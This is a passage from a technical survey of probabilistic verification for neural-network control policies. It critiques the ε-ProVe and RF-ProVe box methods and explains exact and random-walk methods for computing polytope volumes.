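The choice of cuts strongly affects the number of boxes. In an ablation on a two-input network and the same aircraft network, Marzari and colleagues compared five rules:

| Rule for the cut | Safe boxes, two inputs | Safe boxes, aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Widest side, at the median of the safe samples | 731 | 3,540 |
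| Widest side, at their mean | 678 | 1,613 |
| Random side, at their median | 2,319 | 22,853 |
| Random side, at their mean | 1,757 | 31,515 |
| Best separation of safe and unsafe samples | 355 | 2,462 |

All five rules gave a safe share of between 78.5% and 79.0% for the two-input domain, compared with an exact share of 79.1%. Marzari and colleagues chose the last rule, which was the fastest on both networks.

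They also used an exact counter to check all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe returned as safe for another two-input network. Only two boxes contained any unsafe states, which made up 0.031% of one and 0.049% of the other, far below the permitted 0.5%.

The paper also has a theorem that ε-ProVe finds at least a share $((k-2)/k)^d$ of the safe region if that region can be divided into boxes with sides of at least $k\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the minimum side length and $d$ is the number of inputs. For $k = 10$, the share is 64% with two inputs and 33% with five. But a region with slanted sides can't be divided into finitely many boxes, so the theorem doesn't apply to the two-unit network. The theorem also requires $R > 1 - \varepsilon^d$. With $R = 0.995$, every returned box must fill more than 0.5% of the domain, so there can be at most 199 boxes. The experiments returned between 251 and 2,875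 boxes, apart from the cases where a single box covered the whole domain. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good coverage in the experiments, where the safe volume was on average only 1.27% below the reference value.

### RF-ProVe: boxes from many small trees

ε-ProVe produced 4,929 boxes on the controller that steers an aircraft back to its leader, and ran into memory problems at 85% coverage. Marzari and colleagues developed RF-ProVe to describe such regions with fewer boxes.

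RF-ProVe first runs the network on 20,000 random states and labels each one safe or unsafe. It then grows decision trees, each on a different random resample of these states. It builds each tree by repeatedly cutting the domain at one value of one input, choosing the cut that makes the labels on each side as uniform as possible. It stops after at most five successive cuts. The resulting parts, called leaves, are boxes. RF-ProVe takes the leaves whose training points are all unsafe and tests them on new random points. It discards a box if any new point in it is safe.

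RF-ProVe collects the boxes from all trees in a random forest, whereas an ordinary forest classifies a point by a vote of its trees. Because the boxes come from different trees, they can overlap. RF-ProVe removes boxes that lie inside others, estimates the coverage after each tree from 10,000 fresh points, and stops when the estimate reaches the target.

For the two-unit network, the best first cut is at about $x_1 = 3/4$, and the leaf to the right of it covers 80% of the unsafe region. But a tree can only cut between two training points, so the leaf may start at 0.7499, which makes about 0.02% of it safe. The experiments use $R = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.001$. With these values the test uses 1,379 points, and this leaf passes about three times in four. A box with a purity of 99.95% passes only half the time. The test therefore rejects many boxes that meet the requirement, which may be why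 the measured impurity was between 0.06% and 0.3%, below the 0.5% allowed.

The numbers of boxes in the experiments were:

| Task | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe without the test on new points | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 122 | not reported | 15 |
| Pole on a cart | 72 | 19 | 22 |
| Lunar lander | 440 | 190 | 42 |
| Rejoining a leader | 4,929 | 308 | 136 |

Without the test, 3.54% of the returned volume was safe in the lunar lander task and 3.43% in the rejoining task. The test reduced both to 0.3% and barely changed coverage, but it increased the lunar lander run time from 20 to 59 seconds. Part of RF-ProVe's advantage over ε-ProVe in these box counts comes from allowing boxes to overlap, since cutting overlapping boxes into separate ones would produce more of them.

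### Testing a thousand boxes

When there are many boxes, an error probability of 1% per box can make at least one error likely. If 1,000 boxes are all slightly below the required purity, about ten can pass by luck, and the chance that none does can be as low as $0.99^{1000}$, or 0.004%. The usual remedy is to use the union bound, by which the probability of at least one error is no larger than the sum of the individual error probabilities. To keep the total at 1%, each box must pass a test with $\delta = 0.01/1000$. At a required purity of 0.99, this takes 1,146 points per box instead of 459. The number of points per box grows with the logarithm of the number of boxes, so a million boxes need only 1,833 points each.

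The theorem for ε-ProVe includes a correction of this kind. Marzari and colleagues require $n \ge \log_R(1 - \alpha^{1/m})$ sample points per box for an overall confidence $\alpha$ and $m$ returned boxes. With $\alpha = 0.999$, $R = 0.995$ and 10,000 boxes, this is about 3,200 points, and the experiments use 3,500. But $m$ should be the number of boxes tested, because any impure box could pass its test by luck. By the union bound, 3,500 points are enough to keep 99.9% confidence over about 41,600 tests. The experiments allow 18 successive cuts, so in the worst case there would be 524,287 tests and the confidence would fall to 98.7%.

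RF-ProVe does not correct for the number of boxes. Marzari and colleagues aim to bound the impurity of the whole returned set with probability $1-\delta$, but their proof applies the result for one box to every box and adds up the volumes. For 1,024 boxes, they give a total of under 1.5 million new points, which matches the uncorrected $1{,}024 \times 1{,}379 = 1.41$ million. With the union bound, each box needs 2,761 points, for a total of 2.83 million. This only doubles the sampling, so there is little reason to omit the correction.

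The proof also treats overlapping boxes as if they were separate. Suppose two boxes of area 1 share an area of 0.9, and each has a safe patch of area 0.01 outside the shared part. Each box is 99% pure, but their union has an area of 1.1 and contains a safe area of 0.02, so it is only 98.2% pure.

### Reusing the training points

RF-ProVe does not draw new points when a leaf already contains at least $n$ training points. This shortcut is not valid, because the formula for $n$ assumes that the box was fixed before the points were drawn, and the leaf's sides were chosen using the training points, to keep safe ones out.

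For example, suppose a policy has one input and 98.9% of every part of its domain is unsafe, with the rest made up of thin safe stripes. No interval much wider than a stripe reaches a purity of 99%. For an interval chosen in advance, the probability that 459 random points are all unsafe is about 0.6%. But a sample of 20,000 points contains on average 1.3 runs of at least 459 consecutive unsafe points. A program that searches for such runs will usually find one, and would then certify it using the same points it searched. With more inputs there are more possible boxes, which makes it easier to find one whose sampled points are all unsafe by chance. A tree with only five cuts searches far less thoroughly, so the example shows a gap in the proof but doesn't measure how often RF-ProVe goes wrong.

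In the experiments, the shortcut applies only to leaves with at least 1,379 of the 20,000 training points (6.9%). Each tree has at most 14 such leaves, so testing them on new points as well would take little extra computation. The measured impurity stayed below the limit on every task, which suggests that the shortcut did little harm in these experiments.

However, removing it would undermine the proof of the coverage theorem. The proof requires every small cell of the unsafe region to contain at least $n$ training points in some tree, and concludes that RF-ProVe accepts the leaf around the cell. For cells $1/32$ of the domain wide, which Marzari and colleagues associate with five cuts, the theorem requires more than 1.4 million training points for two inputs and 1.4 billion for four. The pole-balancing controller has four inputs, and the experiments used 20,000 points. The evidence for good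 coverage therefore comes from measuring it, as with ε-ProVe.

Other recent methods separate learning from certification. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a classifier to help estimate how many of a network's hidden states lead to a violation, and measures the classifier's error on about 10,000 points not used in training. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also takes boxes from the leaves of trees, but uses linear relaxation to prove boxes safe or unsafe, and refines the undecided ones until the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe output are close enough.

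For some purposes, the boxes don't need a guarantee. The training method in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* draws states from tree boxes to find where a safety certificate fails. It checks every state before training on it and leaves the final proof to a formal verifier. An impure box therefore only wastes samples, but a missed region can leave violations uncorrected.

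### What straight sides cost

Even a perfect test can't make boxes fit a slanted boundary. Divide the domain of the two-unit network into square cells of side $2^{-k}$, with $k \ge 2$, and keep only the cells that are entirely unsafe. The slanted parts of the boundary run diagonally through $2^{k-1}$ cells, and half of each of these is unsafe. The missed area is therefore

$$2^{k-1} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2^{-2k} = 2^{-(k+2)}.$$

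| $k$ | Cell side | Missed area | Coverage | Boxes after merging cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1/4$ | $1/16$ | 80% | 1 |
| 3 | $1/8$ | $1/32$ | 90% | 3 |
| 4 | $1/16$ | $1/64$ | 95% | 7 |

No other set of boxes aligned with the same grid can cover more without including safe states. Adding the cut cells gives an outer cover that is too large by the same amount. For $k = 4$, the two covers give bounds of 29.7% and 32.8% on the violation rate.

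Allowing boxes to include a small safe area increases coverage only slightly. If up to 0.5% of a box may be safe, its corner can extend a little past the slanted side of a right-angled triangle, and the box covers 55% of the triangle instead of 50%. In the two-unit network, the same allowance raises the coverage of three boxes from 90% to about 91%.

With more inputs, the boundary passes through a larger share of the cells. Suppose that a policy is unsafe when the average of its inputs is at least $1/2$, and divide each input into 16 intervals:

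| Inputs | Cells | Cells cut by the boundary | Share cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 16 | 6% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 384 | 9% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 156,480 | 15% |
| 10 | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | about $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ | 24% |

A boundary in $n$ dimensions is $(n-1)$-dimensional, so halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells the boundary cuts by about $2^{n-1}$. That factor is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and 512 for ten. The same halving reduces the missed volume by about half.

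Trees can avoid much of this difficulty if the action depends on only a few inputs, because they can leave the others uncut. RF-ProVe makes at most five cuts to reach a leaf, so each box restricts at most five inputs. On the rejoining task, which has eight inputs, 136 such boxes still reached 90% coverage. This suggests that a few inputs determine the action in most of that domain.

Marzari and colleagues also tested RF-ProVe on synthetic data with 2 to 30 inputs. Coverage stayed above 75% and the error below 5%, while the number of boxes grew only about logarithmically with the number of inputs. They don't specify the shape of the synthetic regions, which were probably much easier to cover than a slanted half of the domain. With 30 inputs and the average rule above, a leaf with five cuts is 95% unsafe only if it restricts five inputs to values above about 0.95. Such a leaf fills roughly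 0.00003% of the domain, so covering 75% of the unsafe region would take more than a million leaves.

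## The volume of one polytope

The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, but a general polytope has no formula that simple. A program can cut the polytope into simpler pieces, add up one term per corner, or estimate the volume from random points. Exact methods work well up to about ten inputs. With many more inputs, random points are usually the only practical choice.

### Simplices and corners

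A simplex in $n$ dimensions is a polytope with $n+1$ corners, such as a triangle in the plane or a tetrahedron in space. If its corners are $v_0, \dots, v_n$, its volume is

$$\frac{1}{n!}\,\bigl|\det(v_1 - v_0,\; \dots,\; v_n - v_0)\bigr|.$$

The unsafe trapezoid of the two-unit network has corners $(3/4, 1/4)$, $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(3/4, 3/4)$. Cutting it from the first corner to the third gives two triangles. From $(3/4, 1/4)$, the edges of the lower triangle are $(1/4, -1/4)$ and $(1/4, 3/4)$. Their determinant is $3/16 + 1/16 = 1/4$, so the triangle's area is half that, $1/8$. The edges of the upper triangle are $(1/4, 3/4)$ and $(0, 1/2)$. Their determinant is $1/8$, so its area is $1/16$. The area of the trapezoid is therefore $1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16$.

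The same procedure works for any polytope, but the number of simplices can grow very quickly with the dimension. By Hadamard's bound on determinants, no simplex inside the 20-dimensional unit cube has a volume above $3 \times 10^{-11}$, so dividing the cube into simplices takes at least 33 billion of them.

Jim Lawrence published a formula in 1991 that needs only one term per corner. It applies to simple polytopes, in which exactly $n$ inequalities hold with equality at each corner. Choose a vector $c$ that is not perpendicular to any edge. At each corner $v$, let $A_v$ contain the $n$ rows that hold with equality there, and write $c$ as a combination of these rows with coefficients $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_n$. Then

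$$\mathrm{vol}(P) = \sum_v \frac{(c \cdot v)^n}{n!\;|\det A_v|\;\gamma_1 \cdots \gamma_n}.$$

For the trapezoid, we drop the three redundant rows and take $c = (0, 1)$, so $c \cdot v$ is the corner's second coordinate. All four determinants have absolute value 1.

| Corner | $c \cdot v$ | $\gamma_1 \gamma_2$ | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3/4, 1/4)$ | $1/4$ | $-1$ | $-1/32$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $0$ | $1$ | $0$ |
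| $(1, 1)$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1/2$ |
| $(3/4, 3/4)$ | $3/4$ | $-1$ | $-9/32$ |

The terms add up to $3/16$ again. One of them is larger than the whole area, and the negative terms cancel most of it. With many inputs, such cancellation can make the computed volume lose most of its accurate digits.

### Where exact software stops

*A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes* (Ge, Ma and Zhang, 2014) reports times, in seconds, for three methods in VINCI, a widely used package for computing exact volumes. Lasserre's method needs only the inequalities. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) describes it as a decomposition into simplices whose volumes count as positive or negative. A second method starts from the corners and enumerates faces. The third, Lawrence's formula, needs both the inequalities and the corners.

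| Polytope | Inputs | Inequalities | Lasserre | Faces | Lawrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 10 | 20 | 0.004 | 0.044 | 0.008 |
| Cube | 15 | 30 | 0.3 | 212.8 | 0.16 |
| Cube | 20 | 40 | too slow | too slow | 8.1 |
| Random | 10 | 20 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.012 |
| Random | 10 | 25 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.072 |
| Random | 10 | 30 | 660 | 5.8 | 0.14 |

Ten extra inequalities made Lasserre's method over 2,000 times slower, although the last run also used an option that saves memory but takes more time. Lawrence's formula looks fastest, but it needs the polytope's corners, which must be found first. Ge and colleagues report that for random polytopes with about 15 inputs, given only as inequalities, finding the corners makes the formula slower than their own random estimate. *Practical volume estimation by a new annealing schedule for cooling convex bodies* (Chalkis, Emiris and Fisikopoulos, 2019)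 puts the practical limit of exact programs at about 15 dimensions for general polytopes.

Many control policies have fewer inputs than that. PREMAP's largest lunar lander run returned 97 inner polytopes over eight inputs. Each has about 19 inequalities, 16 for the sides of its box and three for the comparisons between four actions. Lasserre's method took 0.9 seconds to compute the volume of a random polytope with 25 inequalities in eight dimensions, so computing all 97 volumes exactly would have taken about a minute and a half. That would remove the sampling error from PREMAP's volume check, but software for exact methods still rounds its numbers. For a sheared 10-dimensional cube of volume 1,024, VINCI returned 1,023.86. A proof would need fractions or explicit bounds on the rounding error.

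### Why an exact volume is hard to compute

Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the volume of a polytope exactly is #P-hard. Even a cube with one extra inequality is hard enough. For positive weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$,

$$\mathrm{vol}\{x \in [0,1]^n : a \cdot x \le b\} = \frac{1}{n!\,a_1 \cdots a_n} \sum_{\substack{v \in \{0,1\}^n \\ a \cdot v \le b}} (-1)^{|v|}\,(b - a \cdot v)^n,$$

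where $|v|$ is the number of ones in $v$. For the square with $x_1 + x_2 \le 3/2$, this gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{9}{4} - 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 7/8$, which leaves $1/8$ for the triangle beyond the line.

Each corner $v$ of the cube corresponds to a subset of the weights, and its term joins the sum when $b$ reaches that subset's total weight. Between two consecutive such values of $b$, the volume is a polynomial of degree $n$, so $n+1$ volume computations determine it. If the weights are integers, one can compute from the difference between the polynomials just below and just above an integer $s$ the number of even-sized subsets with total weight $s$ minus the number of odd-sized ones. Adding the same large number to every weight gives subsets of different sizes different totals, so one can count each size separately. A fast exact volume algorithm would therefore give a fast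 way to count the subsets with a given sum, which is a #P-complete problem.

According to the survey by Zhang, Ge and Ma, computing the volume is #P-hard when the polytope is given by only its inequalities or only its corners. When both are given, the difficulty is unknown in general, but Lawrence's formula is fast for simple polytopes. *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of $\ell_\infty$-Contractions* (2026) uses the fact that an exact computation takes time $N^{O(d)}$ for a polytope with $d$ dimensions and a description of length $N$, which is polynomial if $d$ is fixed.

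Approximating the volume is easier, at least with random numbers. Suppose that an algorithm can only test whether a given point lies in the body, and that it tests $m$ points of the unit ball and finds them all inside. The body could be the whole ball or only the convex hull of those points. György Elekes observed in 1986 that the hull fits inside the union of $m$ balls of radius at most $1/2$, each with the segment from the centre to one of the points as its diameter. The hull therefore fills at most $m/2^n$ of the unit ball, which is less than 0.1% for 1,000 points and $n = 20$ inputs. No deterministic algorithm can tell the two bodies apart without exponentially many tests. Testing random points avoids this problem, because nobody can design the body in advance to fit them.

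*A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) points out the contrast between these lower bounds and the randomised polynomial-time algorithm of Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan. Chalkis and colleagues cite Elekes for the claim that polytope volumes are hard even to approximate, but his argument doesn't cover algorithms that can read the polytope's inequalities. For the cube with one extra inequality, Ei Ando and Shuji Kijima found a fast deterministic approximation, which *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (2026) cites.

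With very few inputs, approximating the body by a polytope with few corners can be enough. *How to compute the volume in low dimension?* (2025) builds on algorithms that need about $(R/\varepsilon)^{(d-1)/2}$ corners for a body of radius $R$ and accuracy $\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With $R/\varepsilon = 10{,}000$, that is on the order of 100 corners for two inputs and $10^{18}$ for ten.

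### Why points in a surrounding box are not enough

A simple random method draws uniform points in a box around the polytope and multiplies the box's volume by the fraction that land inside. If the true fraction is $p$, the estimate from $N$ points has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{(1-p)/(pN)}$, so an error of 10% requires about 100 points inside the polytope when $p$ is small.

Hits become extremely rare as the number of inputs grows. A ball fills 79% of its enclosing square in two dimensions, 0.25% of its enclosing cube in ten, and a fraction of about $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ in twenty. One hundred hits therefore take about 40,000 points in ten dimensions and 4 billion in twenty. A simplex with one corner at the origin and the others one unit along each axis fills only $1/n!$ of its box, so one hundred hits in ten dimensions need about 363 million points.

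### A chain of nested bodies

Dyer, Frieze and Kannan avoided this problem in the late 1980s with an algorithm now known as multiphase Monte Carlo. It estimates a long series of moderate shares instead of one tiny share.

The method first rounds the polytope, which means shifting and stretching it until it contains the unit ball and fits inside a ball of moderate radius $r$. The stretching multiplies the volume by a known factor. For the trapezoid, it is enough to move the point $(7/8, 1/2)$ to the origin and multiply all lengths by 8. The trapezoid then contains the unit disc, its farthest corner is $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$ from the origin, and its area is $64 \times 3/16 = 12$.

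Next, the algorithm intersects the polytope with balls of radius $2^{i/n}$ for $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ until a ball contains the whole polytope. This takes six discs for the trapezoid.

| Radius of the disc | Area of the intersection | Ratio to the previous area |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 3.142 | |
| $\sqrt{2}$ | 5.142 | 1.637 |
| $2$ | 7.653 | 1.488 |
| $2\sqrt{2}$ | 10.507 | 1.373 |
| $4$ | 11.987 | 1.141 |
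| $4\sqrt{2}$ | 12.000 | 1.001 |

The program starts with only the first area, $\pi$. It estimates each ratio by drawing points in the larger body and counting how many fall in the smaller one. Of 1,000 points in the second body, about 611 should land in the first. The product of $\pi$ and the five ratios is 12, and dividing by 64 gives back $3/16$.

Each ratio is at most 2, because shrinking a body in the chain towards the centre by a factor of $2^{1/n}$ halves its volume and places it inside the previous body. The number of ratios is about $n \log_2 r$, or 107 for 20 inputs and $r = 40$. Their squared errors add up, so an overall standard error of 10% takes at most about 10,700 points per ratio, or 1.1 million in total. Estimating the volume of a 20-dimensional ball to the same accuracy by sampling from a box around it takes 4 billion points.

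This calculation assumes that the points are uniform and independent. Drawing such points directly from the intersection of a polytope and a ball is difficult, so the algorithm uses a random walk whose position becomes nearly uniform after enough steps.

*Approximate Integer Solution Counts over Linear Arithmetic Constraints* (Ge, 2024) states the resulting guarantee with two parameters, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ times the true value. The error is relative to the volume of the polytope, not of the domain around it. For the trapezoid, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ mean that a run returns an area between 0.169 and 0.206 with probability at least 95%.

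Lowering the failure probability $\delta$ takes relatively little computation. If each run succeeds with probability $2/3$, the median of 83 independent runs fails less than 1% of the time. Lowering the error $\varepsilon$ takes more, since halving it requires four times as many points.

### Hit-and-run, billiards and Gaussians

Each step of hit-and-run, the walk that PREMAP2 also uses, moves to a uniformly random point on a chord of the polytope through the current point. To find the ends of this chord, the program computes, for each inequality $a_i \cdot x \le b_i$, how far it can travel in direction $u$:

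$$t_i = \frac{b_i - a_i \cdot x}{a_i \cdot u}.$$

The smallest positive and the largest negative $t_i$ give the two ends of the chord. In the original trapezoid, the vertical chord through $(7/8, 1/2)$ runs from $x_2 = 1/8$ to $x_2 = 7/8$.

The random-direction form draws $u$ uniformly from all directions. The coordinate form moves parallel to an axis, changing one input per step. With $m$ inequalities, a random-direction step takes about $mn$ operations and a coordinate step about $m$. In tests by Ge and colleagues, ten million steps in 40 dimensions took 61 seconds with random directions and 27 with coordinate directions. The volume estimates also varied less with coordinate directions. For a random polytope with 10 inputs, 25 inequalities and a volume of about 5,730, their standard deviation was 194, compared with 369 for random directions.

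The coordinate walk works well on cubes with sides parallel to the axes. Each step replaces one input with a new uniform value, so the point is exactly uniform once the walk has chosen every input, which takes about 72 steps for 20 inputs. A thin slanted strip is much harder. If $|x_1 - x_2| \le 0.01$ in the unit square, no coordinate step can move farther than 0.02, and the walk needs on the order of ten thousand steps before its position is nearly independent of where it started. With random directions, about one chord in 55 is at least half a unit long, ignoring the strip's ends. Rounding would stretch the strip into a shape closer to a square before the walk starts.

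A billiard walk travels in a straight line and bounces off the walls until it has covered a random distance. Chalkis and Fisikopoulos (2020), in *volesti*, compared four walks on a randomly rotated 200-dimensional cube. By eye, the billiard walk's points looked fairly uniform with only one step between them. The two forms of hit-and-run performed similarly to each other and needed more steps between points. Both did slightly better than the ball walk, which proposes a point in a small ball around its current point and stays put if the proposed point lies outside the polytope.

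Gaussian cooling replaces the nested balls with bell curves. It starts with a Gaussian $f_0$ so narrow that practically all of it lies inside the polytope, which makes its integral known. It then widens the curve in stages until the density is nearly constant across the polytope. With points $x$ drawn from $f_i$ restricted to $P$, the average of $f_{i+1}(x)/f_i(x)$ estimates the ratio

$$\frac{\int_P f_{i+1}(x)\,dx}{\int_P f_i(x)\,dx}.$$

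The product of these ratios leads from the known integral to the volume.

### From $n^{23}$ to $n^3$

Theorists count the calls a volume algorithm makes to a membership oracle, a subroutine that checks whether a point lies in the body. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan's bound was $n^{23}$ calls, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk*, lists the later bounds: $n^5$ by Kannan, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits, $n^4$ by Lovász and Santosh Vempala, and $n^3$ by Ben Cousins and Vempala.

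In the $n^5$ algorithm, about $n$ phases each use about $n$ points, and each point takes about $n^3$ steps. Lovász and Vempala replaced the balls with gradually flattening exponential densities, which reduced the number of phases and the number of points per phase to about $\sqrt{n}$ each. With Gaussian cooling, each point takes about $n^2$ steps.

The $n^3$ bound applies to well-rounded bodies. *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* (2026) shows that estimating the volume of any other convex body takes about $n^3/\varepsilon^2$ oracle calls, plus the calls needed to round it. For a polytope, each call checks all the inequalities, which adds a factor of $mn$ when done from scratch.

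### PolyVest and volesti

For years these bounds had little practical use because the hidden constants were enormous. Ge and colleagues wrote PolyVest to make the method usable. It applies coordinate hit-and-run to the chain of balls, but starts with the outermost body. It then reuses any sampled points that also lie in a smaller body as samples for that body, which saved over 70% of the running time on many polytopes.

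The R package volesti contains three algorithms for estimating volume: a chain of balls, Gaussian cooling, and the "cooling bodies" method of Chalkis and colleagues. Cooling bodies also uses balls, but chooses their radii with statistical tests so that each body has about 10 to 15% of the volume of the one around it. For a 100-dimensional cube, the classical chain of balls has 333 volume ratios to estimate, while cooling bodies used at most nine intermediate bodies.

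| Program | Polytope | Inputs | Inequalities | Seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyVest | Cube | 10 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.8% |
| PolyVest | Random | 10 | 30 | 0.28 | 2.4% |
| PolyVest | Cube | 20 | 40 | 4.5 | 3.8% |
| PolyVest | Cube | 40 | 80 | 73 | 6.8% |
| Cooling bodies | Cube | 40 | 80 | 0.20 | 9.9% |
| Cooling bodies | Cube | 100 | 200 | 3.7 | 3.0% |
| Cooling bodies, coordinate steps | Simplex | 80 | 81 | 2.9 | factor of 3.9 million |
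| Cooling bodies, random directions | Simplex | 80 | 81 | 35 | 6.2% |

Each PolyVest row comes from a single run. The other rows show the difference between the average of ten runs and the true volume, so a single run may be further off. Over repeated runs, the width of PolyVest's 95% intervals was 12 to 23% of the volume, or roughly 6 to 11% either way.

The form of the input also affects the running time. With volesti, Chalkis and Fisikopoulos estimated the volume of an 80-dimensional cube from its 160 inequalities in 0.66 seconds, with an error of 6.8%. Their estimate for an 80-dimensional cross-polytope, given by its 160 corners, had a similar error but took 83 seconds, because each step requires solving linear programs when the polytope is given by its corners.

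The true volume is usually unknown, so Ge and colleagues cut random polytopes in two and checked whether the estimates for the two parts added up to the estimate for the whole. On average, the sum was within 1% of the estimate for the whole for up to 40 inputs. This test detects random error, but it would miss an error that inflates all three estimates by the same factor.

Independent checks against exact volumes are rarer. *On the volumes of the elliptope, metric polytope, and cut polytope* (2026) reports 20 runs of volesti on each of several polytopes from combinatorics, with averages very close to the exact volumes. The 20 runs on the hardest polytope, which had 21 dimensions, took about five minutes in total.

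Volume tools can still fail on very thin polytopes. *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* (2025) reports that neither PolyVest nor VINCI could handle standard benchmarks in which some variables have a range as narrow as $10^{-7}$. The exact pieces of a ReLU policy can be just as thin, since two units may switch along almost the same boundary.

### Proven walks and the walks that programs take

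The $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee depends on the walk being long enough to make its points nearly uniformly distributed. Two papers from August 2026 lowered the proven bound on the number of steps hit-and-run needs for bodies with about the same spread in every direction. The older bound for these bodies was about $n^3$ steps.

Kook and Vempala (2026), in *Spectral Gaps of Hit-and-Run and Coordinate Hit-and-Run*, prove a bound of order

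$$n^2 \log n \,\log(M/\varepsilon),$$

where $M$ measures how far the starting distribution is from uniform and $\varepsilon$ is the distance that remains at the end. For coordinate steps they prove the same with $n^3$. Kook and Vempala disclose that GPT 5.6 Pro suggested a preliminary version of the proof. *Quantitative Convergence of Hit-and-Run Beyond Log-Concavity via Variational Hypocoercivity* (2026) treats the geometric constant behind the factor $\log n$ as bounded, which would remove that factor.

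The other paper, by Zhang, also proves a bound of about $n^2$ steps, but only from a warm start, a distribution whose density is at most $M$ times the uniform density. An earlier $n^2$ result by Yuansi Chen and Ronen Eldan contained the factor $(M/\varepsilon)^{11}$, which Zhang's proof replaces with $\log^3(M/\varepsilon)$. When $M/\varepsilon = 100$, this reduces the factor from $10^{22}$ to about 98.

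| Walk | Operations per step | Proven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hit-and-run, random directions | $mn$ | about $n^2$ |
| Hit-and-run, coordinate directions | $m$ | about $n^3$ |
| Ball walk | $mn$ | about $n^2$ from a warm start |
| Billiard walk, at most $R$ bounces | $(n+R)m$ | no bound as of 2020 |

In 2020, the best bound that Chalkis and Fisikopoulos listed for coordinate hit-and-run had an exponent of 10 in the number of inputs, $n$. Particular shapes can need far fewer steps than even the new bounds suggest. *A Tale of Two Walks* (2026) proves that coordinate hit-and-run needs only about $n \log n$ steps on a simplex, while Kook and Vempala's general bound gives about $n^3 \log n$. For 80 inputs, ignoring constants, that is 350 steps compared with 2.2 million.

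Programs take much shorter walks than the general theorems require. Ge cites numerical studies in which $n$ steps per point were enough for polytopes with dozens of inputs. Chalkis and colleagues call the theoretical bounds too pessimistic and use every step as a sample. Their program stops once the last $2n^2 + 250$ running estimates of a ratio barely differ. A running average also barely changes when the walk is stuck in one part of the polytope, so the program can stop too early.

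That may be what happened on the 80-dimensional simplex. An error of 3.9 million over 17 ratios means each was off by a factor of about 2.4 on average. The problem probably lies in the intermediate bodies, where a ball cuts the simplex and the $n \log n$ theorem doesn't apply. Slow mixing on the simplex itself can't be the reason, since about 350 steps should suffice there and the window held 13,050 estimates. Chalkis and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they observe that random directions are statistically more stable.

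Such a program therefore aims for the requested error but does not guarantee it. Running a second method is a quick check. On the same simplex, Gaussian cooling took 6.4 seconds and was off by less than 1%, so comparing the two results would have revealed the failure immediately. Adding up the volumes of many polytopes requires more of the walk, and *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies* (2026) derives how many hit-and-run steps are enough.

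## The volume of the union, and sampling the policy directly

An unsafe region usually consists of many polytopes. Its volume is the sum of their volumes if they don't overlap; otherwise, a program has to avoid counting the shared parts more than once. A much simpler method, which needs no polytopes, is to run the policy on random states and count how often it picks an unsafe action.

### Adding disjoint pieces

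The exact pieces of a ReLU policy share at most their faces. Suppose that piece $i$ has volume $V_i$, and that every volume estimate has an independent random error with relative standard error $r$. The variances add, so the relative standard error of the total is

$$r\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i V_i^2}}{\sum_i V_i}.$$

For the three pieces of the two-unit network, with areas $3/16$, $1/16$ and $1/16$, the relative error of the total is $r\sqrt{11}/5$, where $r$ is the relative error of each piece. An error of 10% per piece therefore becomes 6.6% for the total. With 100 pieces of equal volume, it becomes 1%. Shared errors don't cancel. If every random walk is too short and each estimate comes out 5% too low, the total is also 5% too low.

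Larger pieces should get more sample points. With $N_i$ points, the error in the volume of piece $i$ is roughly proportional to $V_i/\sqrt{N_i}$, so for a fixed number of points overall, the estimate of the total volume is most accurate when $N_i$ is proportional to $V_i$. Dividing the points equally among the pieces would require 32% more points for the same accuracy in the two-unit network, and 250 times as many with one piece of volume 1 and 999 pieces of volume 0.001.

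The volumes aren't known in advance, so a program needs a rough estimate first. Ge, Ma and Zhang (2015), in *A Tool for Computing and Estimating the Volume of the Solution Space*, present VolCE, which works in this way. VolCE computes the total volume of the solutions of a logical formula made of linear inequalities. For the two-unit network, let $A$ stand for $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ and $B$ for $x_1 \ge x_2$. The unsafe states in the square are those that satisfy

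$$(A \wedge B \wedge x_1 \ge \tfrac34) \;\vee\; (A \wedge \neg B \wedge x_1 + x_2 \ge \tfrac32) \;\vee\; (\neg A \wedge B \wedge x_1 - x_2 \ge \tfrac12).$$

VolCE searches for combinations of true and false inequalities, among the five, that make the whole formula true. It uses linear programming to discard combinations that no point can satisfy. Each remaining combination describes a polytope. No two of these polytopes overlap, because at least one inequality is true in one and false in the other.

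This formula has seven such combinations, although three polytopes are enough to cover the region. The lines $x_1 + x_2 = 3/2$ and $x_1 - x_2 = 1/2$ extend into the trapezoid and cut it into three triangles, and the line $x_1 = 3/4$ halves each of the other two pieces. To reduce the number of polytopes, VolCE drops inequalities that don't affect whether the formula is true. This merges neighbouring polytopes and can bring the number down to three.

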